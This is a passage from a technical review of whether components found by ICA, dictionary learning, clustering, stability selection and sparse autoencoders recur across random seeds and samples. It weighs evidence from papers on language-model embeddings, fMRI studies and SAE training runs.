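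One test of whether ICA finds the same peak each time used four models and ten languages, each paired with English. It fitted 32 components from eight random starting points for every combination of model and language, 320 fits in total, and compared the weights of the peak component between runs. The peak was highly stable in all ten languages for LaBSE and multilingual-e5-large, in nine for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and in seven for bge-m3.

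These counts cover only one of 32 components. Myntti and colleagues also chose this dataset and these models because they produced a lasting peak, so the other components may be less stable. In earlier trials with many more components, ICA either found no peak or did not converge.

In some failures, the runs split between distinct solutions instead of scattering at random. For bge-m3 and Ukrainian, six of the eight runs agreed on one peak and the other two agreed on a different one, so 16 of the 28 pairs of runs agreed. An average correlation would hide this split and make the result look moderately stable.

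Myntti and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure how much of the difference between a sentence and its translation falls on a few components. The coefficient is 0 if all components differ equally and close to 1 if a single component accounts for all of the difference. Its standard deviation across runs was below 1 percent of its average in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and language. At least three of the four combinations with a less stable peak must be among those 39, so a summary number can be reproducible even when the component behind it is not.

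### Convergence is not agreement

Li and colleagues also tried ICA on BERT, an early language model in which a word's vector depends on the surrounding text. The algorithm did not converge, which they attributed mainly to a lack of data. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) had similar trouble with a much larger sample: the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, at one million tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary FastICA converged on only two of the model's 12 layers.

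In the usual implementation, FastICA stops when one minus the absolute cosine between each component's old and new directions falls below a threshold. Liu and Han set the threshold at 0.0001, which allows a change of about 0.8 degrees per update. Two modifications increased the number of layers they accepted:

| | Every component must settle | At least 95% must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original activity | 2 layers | 6 layers |
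| Normalised activity | 8 layers | 10 layers |

Normalising here means dividing the activity vector at each token by its length. Without this step, some tokens with extremely large activity can dominate the fit. The looser rule allows a few components that keep changing, up to 38 in a full set for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. Liu and Han keep these components but label them unstable. If a layer fails the looser rule, they halve the number of components and try again.

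A component is "stable" in this sense if it stopped changing within a single run. Another run may still converge to a different solution, and a component that converges slowly may still end up nearly the same in every run. The increase from two to ten layers therefore reflects better convergence and doesn't measure agreement between runs.

Liu and Han's results for smaller samples illustrate the difference. On 1,000 tokens, with normalised activity and the strict rule, FastICA converged on nine layers, one more than with a million tokens. If these fits used all 768 dimensions, most of their components could hardly be reliable. After whitening, the 1,000 points have an average squared length of 768, so a typical point alone contributes about 77 percent of the variance along its own direction, even in pure Gaussian noise. The data look very non-Gaussian along such a direction, so FastICA may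 converge to it, but a new sample of tokens would not contain the same point.

With a million tokens, this kind of overfitting is a much smaller concern. The components that Liu and Han found were far more non-Gaussian than random directions. Annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 Small and two larger models, 127 of them with high confidence. One component in GPT-2 responded to the word "after" and had a kurtosis of 298.

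Peaks this sharp should be easy to find again, so many of the components would probably recur. But Liu and Han evaluated one accepted fit per layer and did not match it against a fit from another seed. A direct test would repeat the fit with new starting weights, ideally also on a different million tokens, and match the two sets of components.

### Image dictionaries

The instability of classical sparse coding is well known, but direct measurements of it are harder to find. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) states that different starting points typically give different dictionaries, and raises the question of which one to use.

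*Sparse Image Representation with Epitomes* (2011) uses epitomes, small images whose overlapping patches serve as the dictionary elements. Three epitomes learned from the same picture of a boat, with the same settings but different starting points, looked different. The pictures may exaggerate the disagreement, since two epitomes could contain similar patches in different places. According to the paper, ordinary dictionary learning also depends on the starting point but has still been successful in image processing. That success is not surprising for a task such as removing noise, where only the reconstruction matters.

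*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015), by contrast, describes cutting a photograph into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and learning a dictionary of 64 perpendicular elements from random starting points. The algorithm seemed to return the same solution every time, because the final value of the sparsity objective differed by less than 0.1 percent between runs.

Different dictionaries can have the same objective value, so a later version, *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (2015), claims only that the algorithm seems to reach the same optimal value. Its companion paper, *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015), ran a similar experiment with a different algorithm and 100 runs per image. The dictionary elements no longer had to be perpendicular, but the final values again differed by only about 0.1 percent.

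Runs can differ in some of their elements even when their objectives are this close. Suppose the coefficients of all 64 elements are independent, with Laplace distributions of equal scale, and the objective is the sum of their absolute values. Rotating two elements by 45 degrees, so that each becomes an equal mixture of both, raises their contribution to the objective by 6 percent and the total by 0.19 percent, which the experiment would have detected. But if the coefficients of these two elements are a tenth as large as the others, the total rises by only 0.02 percent. Fine details in photographs usually have much smaller coefficients than coarse patterns, so the elements for fine details could differ between runs without a noticeable effect on the objective.

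Even so, the consistent values make it unlikely that many runs were stuck at much worse solutions. The dictionaries in both experiments had as many elements as each patch had pixels. The result may not hold for overcomplete dictionaries, which have more freedom.

The data also affect which dictionary an algorithm learns. *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (2015) reports an experiment on two photographs, with the same starting dictionary and 63 elements for each. The dictionary for one photograph contained many more fine wave patterns, which captured the texture of a scarf. The two photographs contain different structure, so this difference is not a sign of instability.

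### Measuring the instability of a whole dictionary

Stability-driven NMF (staNMF) is a more systematic test for non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes data as sums of non-negative elements with non-negative weights. Its instability score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of dictionaries from repeated fits, based on the correlations between their elements. *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* applies staNMF to maps of gene activity in the mouse brain.

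The score depends on the matching rule. The mouse study uses one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm or an Amari-type error, one form of which averages the elements' best matches in both directions. For the two small dictionaries in the first section, one-to-one matching gives a dissimilarity of 0.33, while the two-way average gives 0.21 because two elements can share a partner. Like the MCC, the score is an average, so in a dictionary of 20 elements, an element that never recurs adds at most 0.05 to the score.

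## Whether a stable component is more likely to be genuine

A component that returns in every run looks trustworthy, but its return is evidence that it is genuine only if spurious components return less often. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after recurrence = odds before × P(recurs | genuine) / P(recurs | spurious)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a genuine component recurs divided by the probability that a spurious one does. Suppose that half of all components are genuine and that a genuine component recurs with probability 0.8. If spurious components recur with probability 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a component that recurs has a 0.8 probability of being genuine. If spurious components recur with probability 0.6, the ratio is only 1.33, and that probability falls to 0.57, not much more than the initial 0.5.

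The next table keeps 0.8 for genuine components and varies the other two numbers:

| Recurrence of spurious components | Probability genuine if it recurs (half genuine at the start) | Probability genuine if it recurs (a fifth genuine at the start) | Probability genuine if it does not recur (half genuine at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
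| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

In the last row, spurious components are more stable than genuine ones, so a component that recurs is less likely to be genuine than one that doesn't.

More runs measure a component's recurrence more precisely, but they can't separate a genuine component from a spurious one that the data or the algorithm produces every time. Suppose 80 percent of genuine components and 20 percent of spurious ones return in every run, and the rest never return. A component that returns then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of being genuine, whether the algorithm is repeated once or 100 times.

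In practice, researchers rarely know how often spurious components recur. They can measure this in simulations, and in the tests of Meinecke and colleagues, components with low uncertainty did tend to have small errors. In a real recording, known disturbances such as heartbeats give some idea of how often genuine components recur, but there is usually no comparable set of components known to be spurious. The unexplained MEG cluster that was as stable as the heartbeat could be genuine or spurious.

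### Stable errors and unstable sources

A spurious component can come from the algorithm, the sample or the model's assumptions. It will recur if the repeated runs don't change its cause.

A deterministic algorithm such as PCA returns the same components under every seed, whether they are genuine or spurious, so their recurrence is no evidence that they are genuine (the likelihood ratio is 1). Resampling is more useful here, because a component that depends on a few unusual data points will change when a resample omits those points.

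Resampling won't reveal an error if the model is wrong in the same way for every sample. If the user asks for too few components, for example, ICA may merge the same two sources each time. The wrong global optima that Wei found for some two-peaked sources would also recur across new seeds and samples, because they result from the contrast function and the source distributions.

An artefact's component can be genuine or spurious in the sense used here. A heartbeat or a digital watch is a distinct source in the process that produced the recording, so its component is genuine even though it isn't brain activity. An artefact of overfitting, such as a component built around one extreme data point, is spurious.

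A neuroscientist who wants to isolate brain activity therefore needs other criteria besides stability, and selecting stable components can increase the share of artefacts. Suppose a recording yields five artefacts that recur with probability 0.9 and ten brain sources that recur with probability 0.5. Artefacts make up a third of the 15 sources but, on average, 47 percent of those that recur.

Some genuine sources, such as nearly Gaussian ones, are also hard to recover consistently. Weak sources can be unstable because of PCA. If it keeps only the 20 strongest directions, it may include a source near the cutoff in some bootstrap samples and drop it in others.

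A bootstrap sample may omit a rare source. If a source is active in only one person in a large group study, about 37 percent of bootstrap samples will omit that person. If it is active in two people, about 14 percent will omit both. No algorithm could find the source in those samples, however clear it was in the original data.

### What makes a clustering stable

The best-developed theory of this problem concerns clustering, where people often choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable result. The idea is that an algorithm has to split a real cluster arbitrarily if the number is too high, or merge some arbitrarily if it is too low, so in both cases its results should differ between samples.

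*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) argues that stability usually doesn't indicate that a clustering is genuine. It defines the distance between two clusterings as the probability that two random points share a cluster in one but not in the other. An algorithm is stable if the average distance between its results on two independent samples goes to zero as the samples grow. By this definition, an algorithm that always puts all points in one cluster is perfectly stable.

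Their main theorem covers algorithms that minimise a cost and get arbitrarily close to its minimum given enough data. Such an algorithm is stable if only one clustering has the minimum cost. With a large sample, the algorithm almost always returns a clustering whose cost is close to the minimum. Because the minimum is unique, that clustering must be close to the optimal one. Clusterings from two large samples are therefore almost always close to each other.

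This argument holds even when the number of clusters is wrong. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of data spread evenly between 0 and 1, which has no clusters. The k-means algorithm places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. For every k, the unique best solution cuts the interval into k equal pieces, so k-means is stable whatever number the user chooses.

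Another of their examples has two obvious clusters, with half the data spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. If the user asks for three clusters, k-means has to split one of the intervals. The centres 2, 13 and 15 do as well as 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable, as one would usually expect. But the instability depends on this tie. If the left interval holds 49 percent of the data and the right one 51 percent, splitting the right interval gives an average squared distance of 0.823, against 0.843 for splitting the left. There is now one best solution, so k-means becomes stable with the wrong number of clusters.

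The same reasoning applies to ICA, which also optimises a function of the data. In the earlier recording where an electrode moved and turned the axes by 45 degrees, kurtosis was the same in every direction because the move came halfway through. If the electrode instead moves after 60 percent of the recording, kurtosis is 2.4 along the original axes and 2.1 halfway between them. With enough data, an algorithm that maximises kurtosis will then return the original axes every time, even though each component is an equal mixture of the two sources for the last 40 percent of the recording.

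Ben-David and colleagues proved that an algorithm is unstable when its optimal solutions are symmetric, and conjectured that it is unstable whenever it has more than one optimal solution. *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, by Ben-David, Pál and Simon, then settled the main open question by showing that the stability of k-means depends only on the number of optimal solutions.

One reply is that these results describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, while real samples are finite. In the example with 49 and 51 percent, k-means would by chance split the lighter interval in about a third of samples of 1,000 points. This instability would correctly warn the user against three clusters. With 100,000 points, k-means would split the heavier interval in almost every sample, and the warning would disappear.

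This reply is hard to turn into a general rule. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that a clustering is stable if few points lie near the boundaries between its clusters. Such sparse boundaries would suggest real clusters, but a stable clustering may also have many points near its boundaries. They also conclude that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can limit the gap between stability in a finite sample and stability in the long run. Despite these criticisms, *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) still describes choosing the most stable number of clusters as a popular method.

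For ICA, more data makes stability better evidence against components that arise by chance, but not against components that come from a wrong model. This is because chance peaks in the contrast function shrink as the sample grows, while peaks caused by a wrong assumption remain and become easier to find consistently.

### Stability selection

In a related problem, stability provably limits the number of errors. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, study how to find which of p measured variables, such as the activity of thousands of genes, help to predict an outcome. A common tool is the Lasso, a form of regression that uses the same L1 penalty as sparse coding and sets most coefficients to zero.

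Stability selection runs the Lasso, or another selection method, on many random halves of the data, and keeps the variables that it selects in at least a fraction π of them. Let q be the average number of variables selected from one half, and V the number of irrelevant variables that stability selection keeps. Then

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

for π above 0.5, under two assumptions. The method must do no worse than random guessing, and the irrelevant variables must be exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of selecting them. No irrelevant variable can then have a better chance of selection than another.

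Suppose there are 1,000 variables, the Lasso selects 50 from each half, and π is 0.9. The bound is 2,500/(0.8 × 1,000), or about 3.1 false selections on average. If π is 0.6, the bound rises to 12.5. With π at 0.9, the bound falls to one false selection only if the Lasso selects no more than about 28 variables from each half.

The bound is easiest to explain with a variant from *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011), which repeatedly splits the data into two halves and runs the method on both. Under the two assumptions, the method selects an irrelevant variable from a given half with probability at most q/p, or 5 percent here. The halves share no data, so the probability of selecting it from both is at most 0.25 percent. A variable selected in 90 percent of all halves must be selected from both halves in at least 80 percent of the splits. For an irrelevant variable,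 the expected share of such splits is at most 0.25 percent, so the probability that the share reaches 80 percent is at most 0.0025/0.8, or 0.31 percent. Across 1,000 variables, the expected number of irrelevant variables that reach the 90 percent threshold is therefore at most 3.1.

In Bayes' rule, this limits the probability of selecting an irrelevant variable. If stability selection keeps a relevant variable half the time, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.5/0.0031, or about 160. Even so, many of the selected variables may still be irrelevant. If only eight of the 1,000 variables are relevant, stability selection keeps on average four of them and up to 3.1 irrelevant ones, so as few as 56 percent of its selections may be relevant.

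Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on data from 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes and the production of vitamin B2 measured in each. They chose six genes from the 200 most strongly associated with production, and shuffled the activity values of the other 4,082 across the samples to make those genes irrelevant. The Lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by stability instead, the top four were among the six unshuffled genes.

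This directly measures how often spurious candidates recur, which ICA studies usually do not measure. The test is fairly easy, though, because shuffling destroyed any real correlation between the irrelevant genes and the six relevant ones. No irrelevant gene could therefore systematically stand in for a relevant one.

This can happen in real data. Suppose an irrelevant variable is close to the sum of two relevant ones. The Lasso may select it instead of them on every subsample, because one coefficient incurs a smaller penalty than two, just as sparse coding selected the diagonal element in the first section. Such a variable is stable but irrelevant, and it violates the exchangeability assumption. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, although they report that the bound held up very well on real data. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) likewise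 calls the condition restrictive but apparently far from necessary.

Shah and Samworth remove the assumption by instead bounding the number of selected variables with a low selection probability, whether or not those variables are relevant. With 1,000 variables, 50 selections per half and π at 0.6, their version keeps on average at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single run on half the data does. The bound holds for any data and any selection method. But it does not cover an irrelevant variable that the Lasso almost always selects, because that variable has a high selection probability.

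Another approach is to vary more than the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised Lasso gives each variable a different random penalty in each run, so an irrelevant variable that is selected only because it incurs a slightly smaller penalty will be left out in some runs. In the vitamin test, it ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one. ICA users could do something similar by varying the contrast function or the number of components along with the seed, but this wouldn't come with a proven bound.

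Even the randomised version can miss relevant variables with small coefficients. These variables, like weak sources in ICA, may fail a stability test even though they are genuine.

### Why the bound does not carry over to ICA

Stability selection works from a list of p variables that is fixed before anyone looks at the data, so gene 17 is the same gene on every subsample. Each ICA run produces its own components, which can point in any direction, so the analyst has to decide how similar two components must be to count as the same one.

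The probability of a chance match depends on the similarity threshold and the number of dimensions. Two random directions have an absolute correlation above 0.9 with probability 0.29 in two dimensions and 0.10 in three. In 48 dimensions, the probability of an absolute correlation above even 0.5 is only about 1 in 4,000. Replacing p with the number of directions that count as different would make the result depend on the threshold, since that number changes with it.

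ICA also doesn't select components. It returns 20 from 20-dimensional data whether the data contain 20 sources or none. Setting p = q = 20 and π = 0.9 gives a bound of 25 false selections, which is useless because there are only 20 candidates.

Exchangeability would also be doubtful. It would require every spurious direction to be equally likely, but an outlier or a faulty sensor can make the algorithm converge on the same direction in run after run.

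### Networks, noise and artefacts in 1,084 people

Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021) show in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* how stable ICA can be when data are plentiful. They used 15-minute resting fMRI scans from 1,084 people, ran ICASSO with 50 bootstrap samples of people, and repeated the analysis with different numbers of components, from 2 to 300.

The median Iq stayed above 0.95 throughout. The average stayed above 0.9 until 270 components and was at least 0.88 at 300. But not every component was stable. The lowest Iq was high with 20 components but only 0.66 with 30. That minimum is less certain than the other figures because it was the only part of the distribution still changing in a check with up to 100 bootstrap samples.

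Wylie and colleagues also looked for two kinds of components that do not represent activity in grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies are. The first kind is noise from white matter or the fluid around the brain. They flagged a component as noise if its map had an absolute correlation above 0.2 with a standard map of either one. Such components were rare, since only the most extreme 0.2 percent of the correlations exceeded this cutoff, but some appeared even after the data had been automatically cleaned.

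They also searched for overfitting artefacts, which they call "spikes and bumps". They counted a map as one only if it had a very high peak, a largest cluster under 40 cubic centimetres and weights near zero everywhere else. These maps typically showed a streak no more than three image points wide. They were scattered through all types of tissue, so they are unlikely to reflect brain networks. Components that matched known networks formed a clearly separate group on the same measures.

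Wylie and colleagues report Iq only by the number of components, so we can't tell whether noise and artefacts had lower Iq values than networks. The first unstable component and the first white-matter component both appeared when they asked for 30 components, but they don't identify the two as the same component, so this could be a coincidence.

The study does show that a component can have a significant Iq and still be noise or an artefact. Every component, including those Wylie and colleagues flagged as noise or artefacts, had an Iq far above the values they got by shuffling estimates between clusters (p < 0.001 after correction). Shuffled clusters mix unrelated estimates, so almost any component that recurs at all will have a higher Iq. Wylie and colleagues identified the suspicious components from the maps, not the stability scores.

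Some real networks may have low Iq scores. As the number of components increases, ICA divides large networks into smaller ones. With seven components, ICA found one frontoparietal control network covering both sides of the brain. With eight, it found only a right-sided version, and with nine, it found the left side as a separate component. Near such a transition, some bootstrap samples may produce the whole network and others its parts, which lowers Iq even if both descriptions are reasonable.

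To test this explanation, Wylie and colleagues took a similarity-weighted average of each component's Iq and those of its best matches in the analyses with the next smaller and next larger numbers of components. The lowest scores rose, but averaging a very low score with its matches' scores usually raises it, whatever made it low, so this is weaker support than it seems. If a component with an Iq of 0.66 has three matches with an Iq of 0.95 and correlations of 0.7, its weighted score is 0.86. They also excluded the overfitting artefacts from the weighted scores but not from the original ones.

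Changing the preprocessing had a larger effect than resampling people. In the two-component analysis, Wylie and colleagues first used PCA to reduce the data to two dimensions, and ICA returned two large networks. When they kept 30 dimensions but still asked for two components, ICA returned an entirely different pair, centred on fluid and general brain tissue. Resampling people with either setting held fixed would not have revealed this difference.

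### Testing consistency across people

A separate dataset is a harder test than a bootstrap sample. *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA* uses both. Within each of four fMRI datasets, most components had a stability index above 0.8, and at most six fell between 0.6 and 0.8. The study then matched 42 components identified as brain networks in one dataset to components in the other three. Of the 252 correlations within the matched groups, 222 were at least 0.5, but 13 of the 42 networks had at least one correlation below that. Stable components therefore mostly replicated, but since all 42 had already been selected as networks, the comparison doesn't show whether unstable or spurious components would have replicated less often.

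The cutoff of 0.5 is also arbitrary. A significance test requires an estimate of how similar two components would be by chance, which ISCTEST provides. Hyvärinen (2011), in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, proposed a null hypothesis based on consistency between people. The original version compared columns of the mixing matrix, which suits EEG and MEG, where these columns describe patterns across the sensors. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, extended the test to the components themselves, which in most fMRI studies are brain maps.

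The user runs ICA separately on each person, or on each session or half of the data from one person. Under the null hypothesis, whitening worked but the rotation ICA then found is random. The squared similarity between two components from different people then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2, where n is the number of dimensions. Its average is 1/n, so chance similarities are smaller with more dimensions.

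Brain maps complicate this, because people's brains also differ and neighbouring image points are correlated. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore estimate an effective dimension from the data,

ñ = 1 / (average squared similarity between components of different people)

and use it in place of n. For fMRI it is typically in the hundreds.

The test must also correct for the number of comparisons. With ten people and 48 components each, there are 45 pairs of people and 2,160 tests. Keeping the probability of any false cluster below 5 percent requires a significance level of 0.05/2,160, or about 0.00002, for each test. If ñ is 300, the best match among 48 components must have a correlation of at least about 0.29 to meet that level. A match can therefore be highly significant and still account for less than a tenth of the variance. Once a cluster exists, the test uses a less strict level for adding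 components from other people.

In simulations with 12 people and a target error rate of 10 percent, the probability of a false cluster stayed at or below about 10 percent when the noise was Gaussian. With heavy-tailed noise it reached 15 percent. On real resting scans from ten people, with a target of 5 percent and the strictest rule for adding components, the results depended on how many dimensions PCA kept:

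| Dimensions per person | Clusters | Components in a cluster | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 76 | 30% |
| 48 | 36 | 149 | 31% |
| 75 | 93 | 365 | 49% |

ISCTEST limits the probability of a false cluster, at least when its assumptions hold, whereas an Iq of 0.8 has no known error rate. ISCTEST also compares runs that share no data, so a chance peak in one person's recording is unlikely to appear in another's. Both features reduce how often chance components recur, which is one of the terms in the likelihood ratio.

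Consistency tests don't rule out errors common to everyone's data. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar note that artefacts sometimes form consistent clusters too, and that they know of no systematic difference in consistency between artefacts and brain activity. A scanner fault that affects every session would pass the test because, like a brain network, it recurs across sessions.

A significant match also doesn't prove that the individual axes are right. Suppose everyone's data contain the same plane spanned by two Gaussian sources. ICA then returns arbitrary axes within that plane, but each of one person's axes still has a correlation of at least 0.71 with one of another person's. If the maps are otherwise the same, this is far above the 0.29 needed for significance. The null hypothesis assumes a random rotation of the whole space, so rejecting it may show only that people share the plane.

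Hyvärinen says that ISCTEST is incompatible with ICASSO and that users should run ordinary ICA on each dataset. A likely reason is that ISCTEST assumes each person's components are uncorrelated, and ICASSO's centrotypes usually aren't. Each person's result then depends on one run, so a component that the run missed can't be matched with anyone else's. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar suggest that this randomness may be one reason components hardly ever appeared in more than half of the people.

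Even clusters that looked like well-known networks did not include components from all ten people. Those resembling part of the default mode network and a motor network contained components from only six people, and an auditory one from five. The other people probably had these networks too, but ICA may have divided them differently, or their maps may have differed too much to match.

A component's failure to match across participants is only weak evidence of an error, especially because anatomy varies from person to person. Groppe (2009) therefore recommends testing reliability within each participant, whether or not a comparison across participants follows.

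## How far sparse autoencoder features depend on the seed

Researchers have measured the seed dependence of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much more directly than that of classical sparse coding. Part of the interest comes from the hope of listing every feature that a language model uses. According to Paulo and Belrose, such a list might let people check that a model will never lie. But if the list changes with the seed, a single run cannot provide a complete one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, lists instability across seeds as a failure mode of SAEs.

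### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose first trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small language model with public training text. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of the model's sixth feed-forward layer (MLP) over 8 billion tokens. The tokens and their order were the same for both, so only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features by the paper's criterion from the first section (encoder and decoder agree on the match, with cosines of at least 0.7).

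The cosine similarities formed a high group and a low group, so a cutoff between them is less arbitrary than it would be for a single broad peak. But the exact percentage still depends on the cutoff. Features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, so many of them probably fell just short of 0.7. The other features averaged 0.33.

The overlap was lower for Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, again trained on a feed-forward layer, shared 30 percent of their features.

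To see whether the missing features would appear in other runs, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35 percent of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in any other run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, would be missing from all eight. So some features must recur in most runs and others in almost none.

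The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would remain unique even with many more seeds, but it is an extrapolation from only nine runs.

Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. Balagansky and colleagues used it to match features between neighbouring layers, with good results. DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches likely depend on this. Two dictionaries with the same starting weights may end up alike partly because neither changed much during training. Since the collection has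 no second seed, it can't show how large this effect is.

### Dictionary size, k and training length

On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared fewer features when the dictionary was larger or when k, the number of features that a TopK SAE keeps active, was higher. Longer training increased the overlap. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

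The effect of k is consistent with the theory of unique dictionaries. The spark condition requires every set of 2k features to be linearly independent, which is harder to satisfy as k grows. The effect of dictionary size could come from the selection ambiguity described earlier.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the non-convex training objective, which has many local optima, though they had expected these optima to share more features. They also considered feature absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for the word "lion", activates in place of a general feature for words starting with L. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it tends to increase with longer training, whereas seed dependence decreased.

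The SAE for Llama had four times as many features as the one for Pythia, and increasing the number of features lowered the overlap on Pythia itself. The drop from 42 to 30 percent may therefore be due to the larger SAE, the larger language model, or both.

### How often a feature returns in 96 runs

Nine runs give only a rough estimate of how often a particular feature recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, the same small language model that Liu and Han analysed with ICA. They used the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features and a k of 64, and was trained on 1 billion tokens. All runs received the data in the same order, as in the Pythia experiments.

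They take one run as the anchor and define the reappearance probability of its feature i as

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs containing a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature i) / 95

The cosine compares only decoder columns. Two anchor features may match the same feature in another run, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matches. If a feature's true probability is 0.5, the standard error of this estimate is 0.05, whereas it would be 0.18 with eight other runs.

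The probabilities had two peaks, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. In the main setting, 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable, and many of the rest were just below the 95 percent threshold. The average probability was about 0.75, so two runs shared on average about three quarters of their features under this matching rule.

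As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent. It was 9.8 percent in the standard runs with 1 billion tokens, so using ten times as much data reduced the share by less than a fifth. The share of stable features continued to grow, but more and more slowly.

These results are much more favourable than those of Paulo and Belrose, and the choice of language model doesn't seem to be the reason. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the percentage of unstable features for some of the layers:

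| Language model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on Pythia, one team found that at most 11 percent of features were unstable in any layer it tested, while Paulo and Belrose found that 35 percent appeared in only one of nine runs. Part of the gap comes from the number of runs. A feature that reappears with probability 0.1 isn't unstable by the 5 percent rule, but it has a 43 percent chance of being absent from eight other runs. The two teams also trained on different parts of the model, one on the residual stream and the other on the output of a feed-forward layer.

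The matching rule may also matter, because Paulo and Belrose require both the encoders and the decoders to agree. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both a decoder-only rule and a stricter rule of this kind to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7 percent met the stricter rule. The difference was probably smaller on Pythia, where Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

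The table also shows that the unstable share can fall or rise as the dictionary grows. It fell in GPT-2 but jumped to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia with 65,536 features. The stable and unstable shares can also fall together. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share fell slightly, from 44.7 to 43.2 percent, so a larger share of features ended up in between.

The paper reports both 8.0 and 9.8 percent for layer 7 of GPT-2, in what appears to be the same setting, so differences of one or two percentage points between configurations are too small to interpret.

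### Stability by architecture

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. Besides the standard ReLU version with an L1 penalty and TopK, they tested three others:

- BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so individual tokens can use more or fewer.
- HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.
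- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

| Architecture | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
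| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the data less well. With about 60 active features, their reconstructions did not reproduce 16.7 percent of the data's variance, compared with 10.8 percent for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

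ReLU with 91 active features and TopK with 32 have nearly the same explained variance, 0.856 and 0.862, yet 0.6 percent of the ReLU features are unstable, compared with 5.3 percent of the TopK features. Poorer reconstruction therefore can't be the whole reason ReLU is more stable. In this comparison, greater stability comes with less sparsity, since ReLU needs almost three times as many active features for each token.

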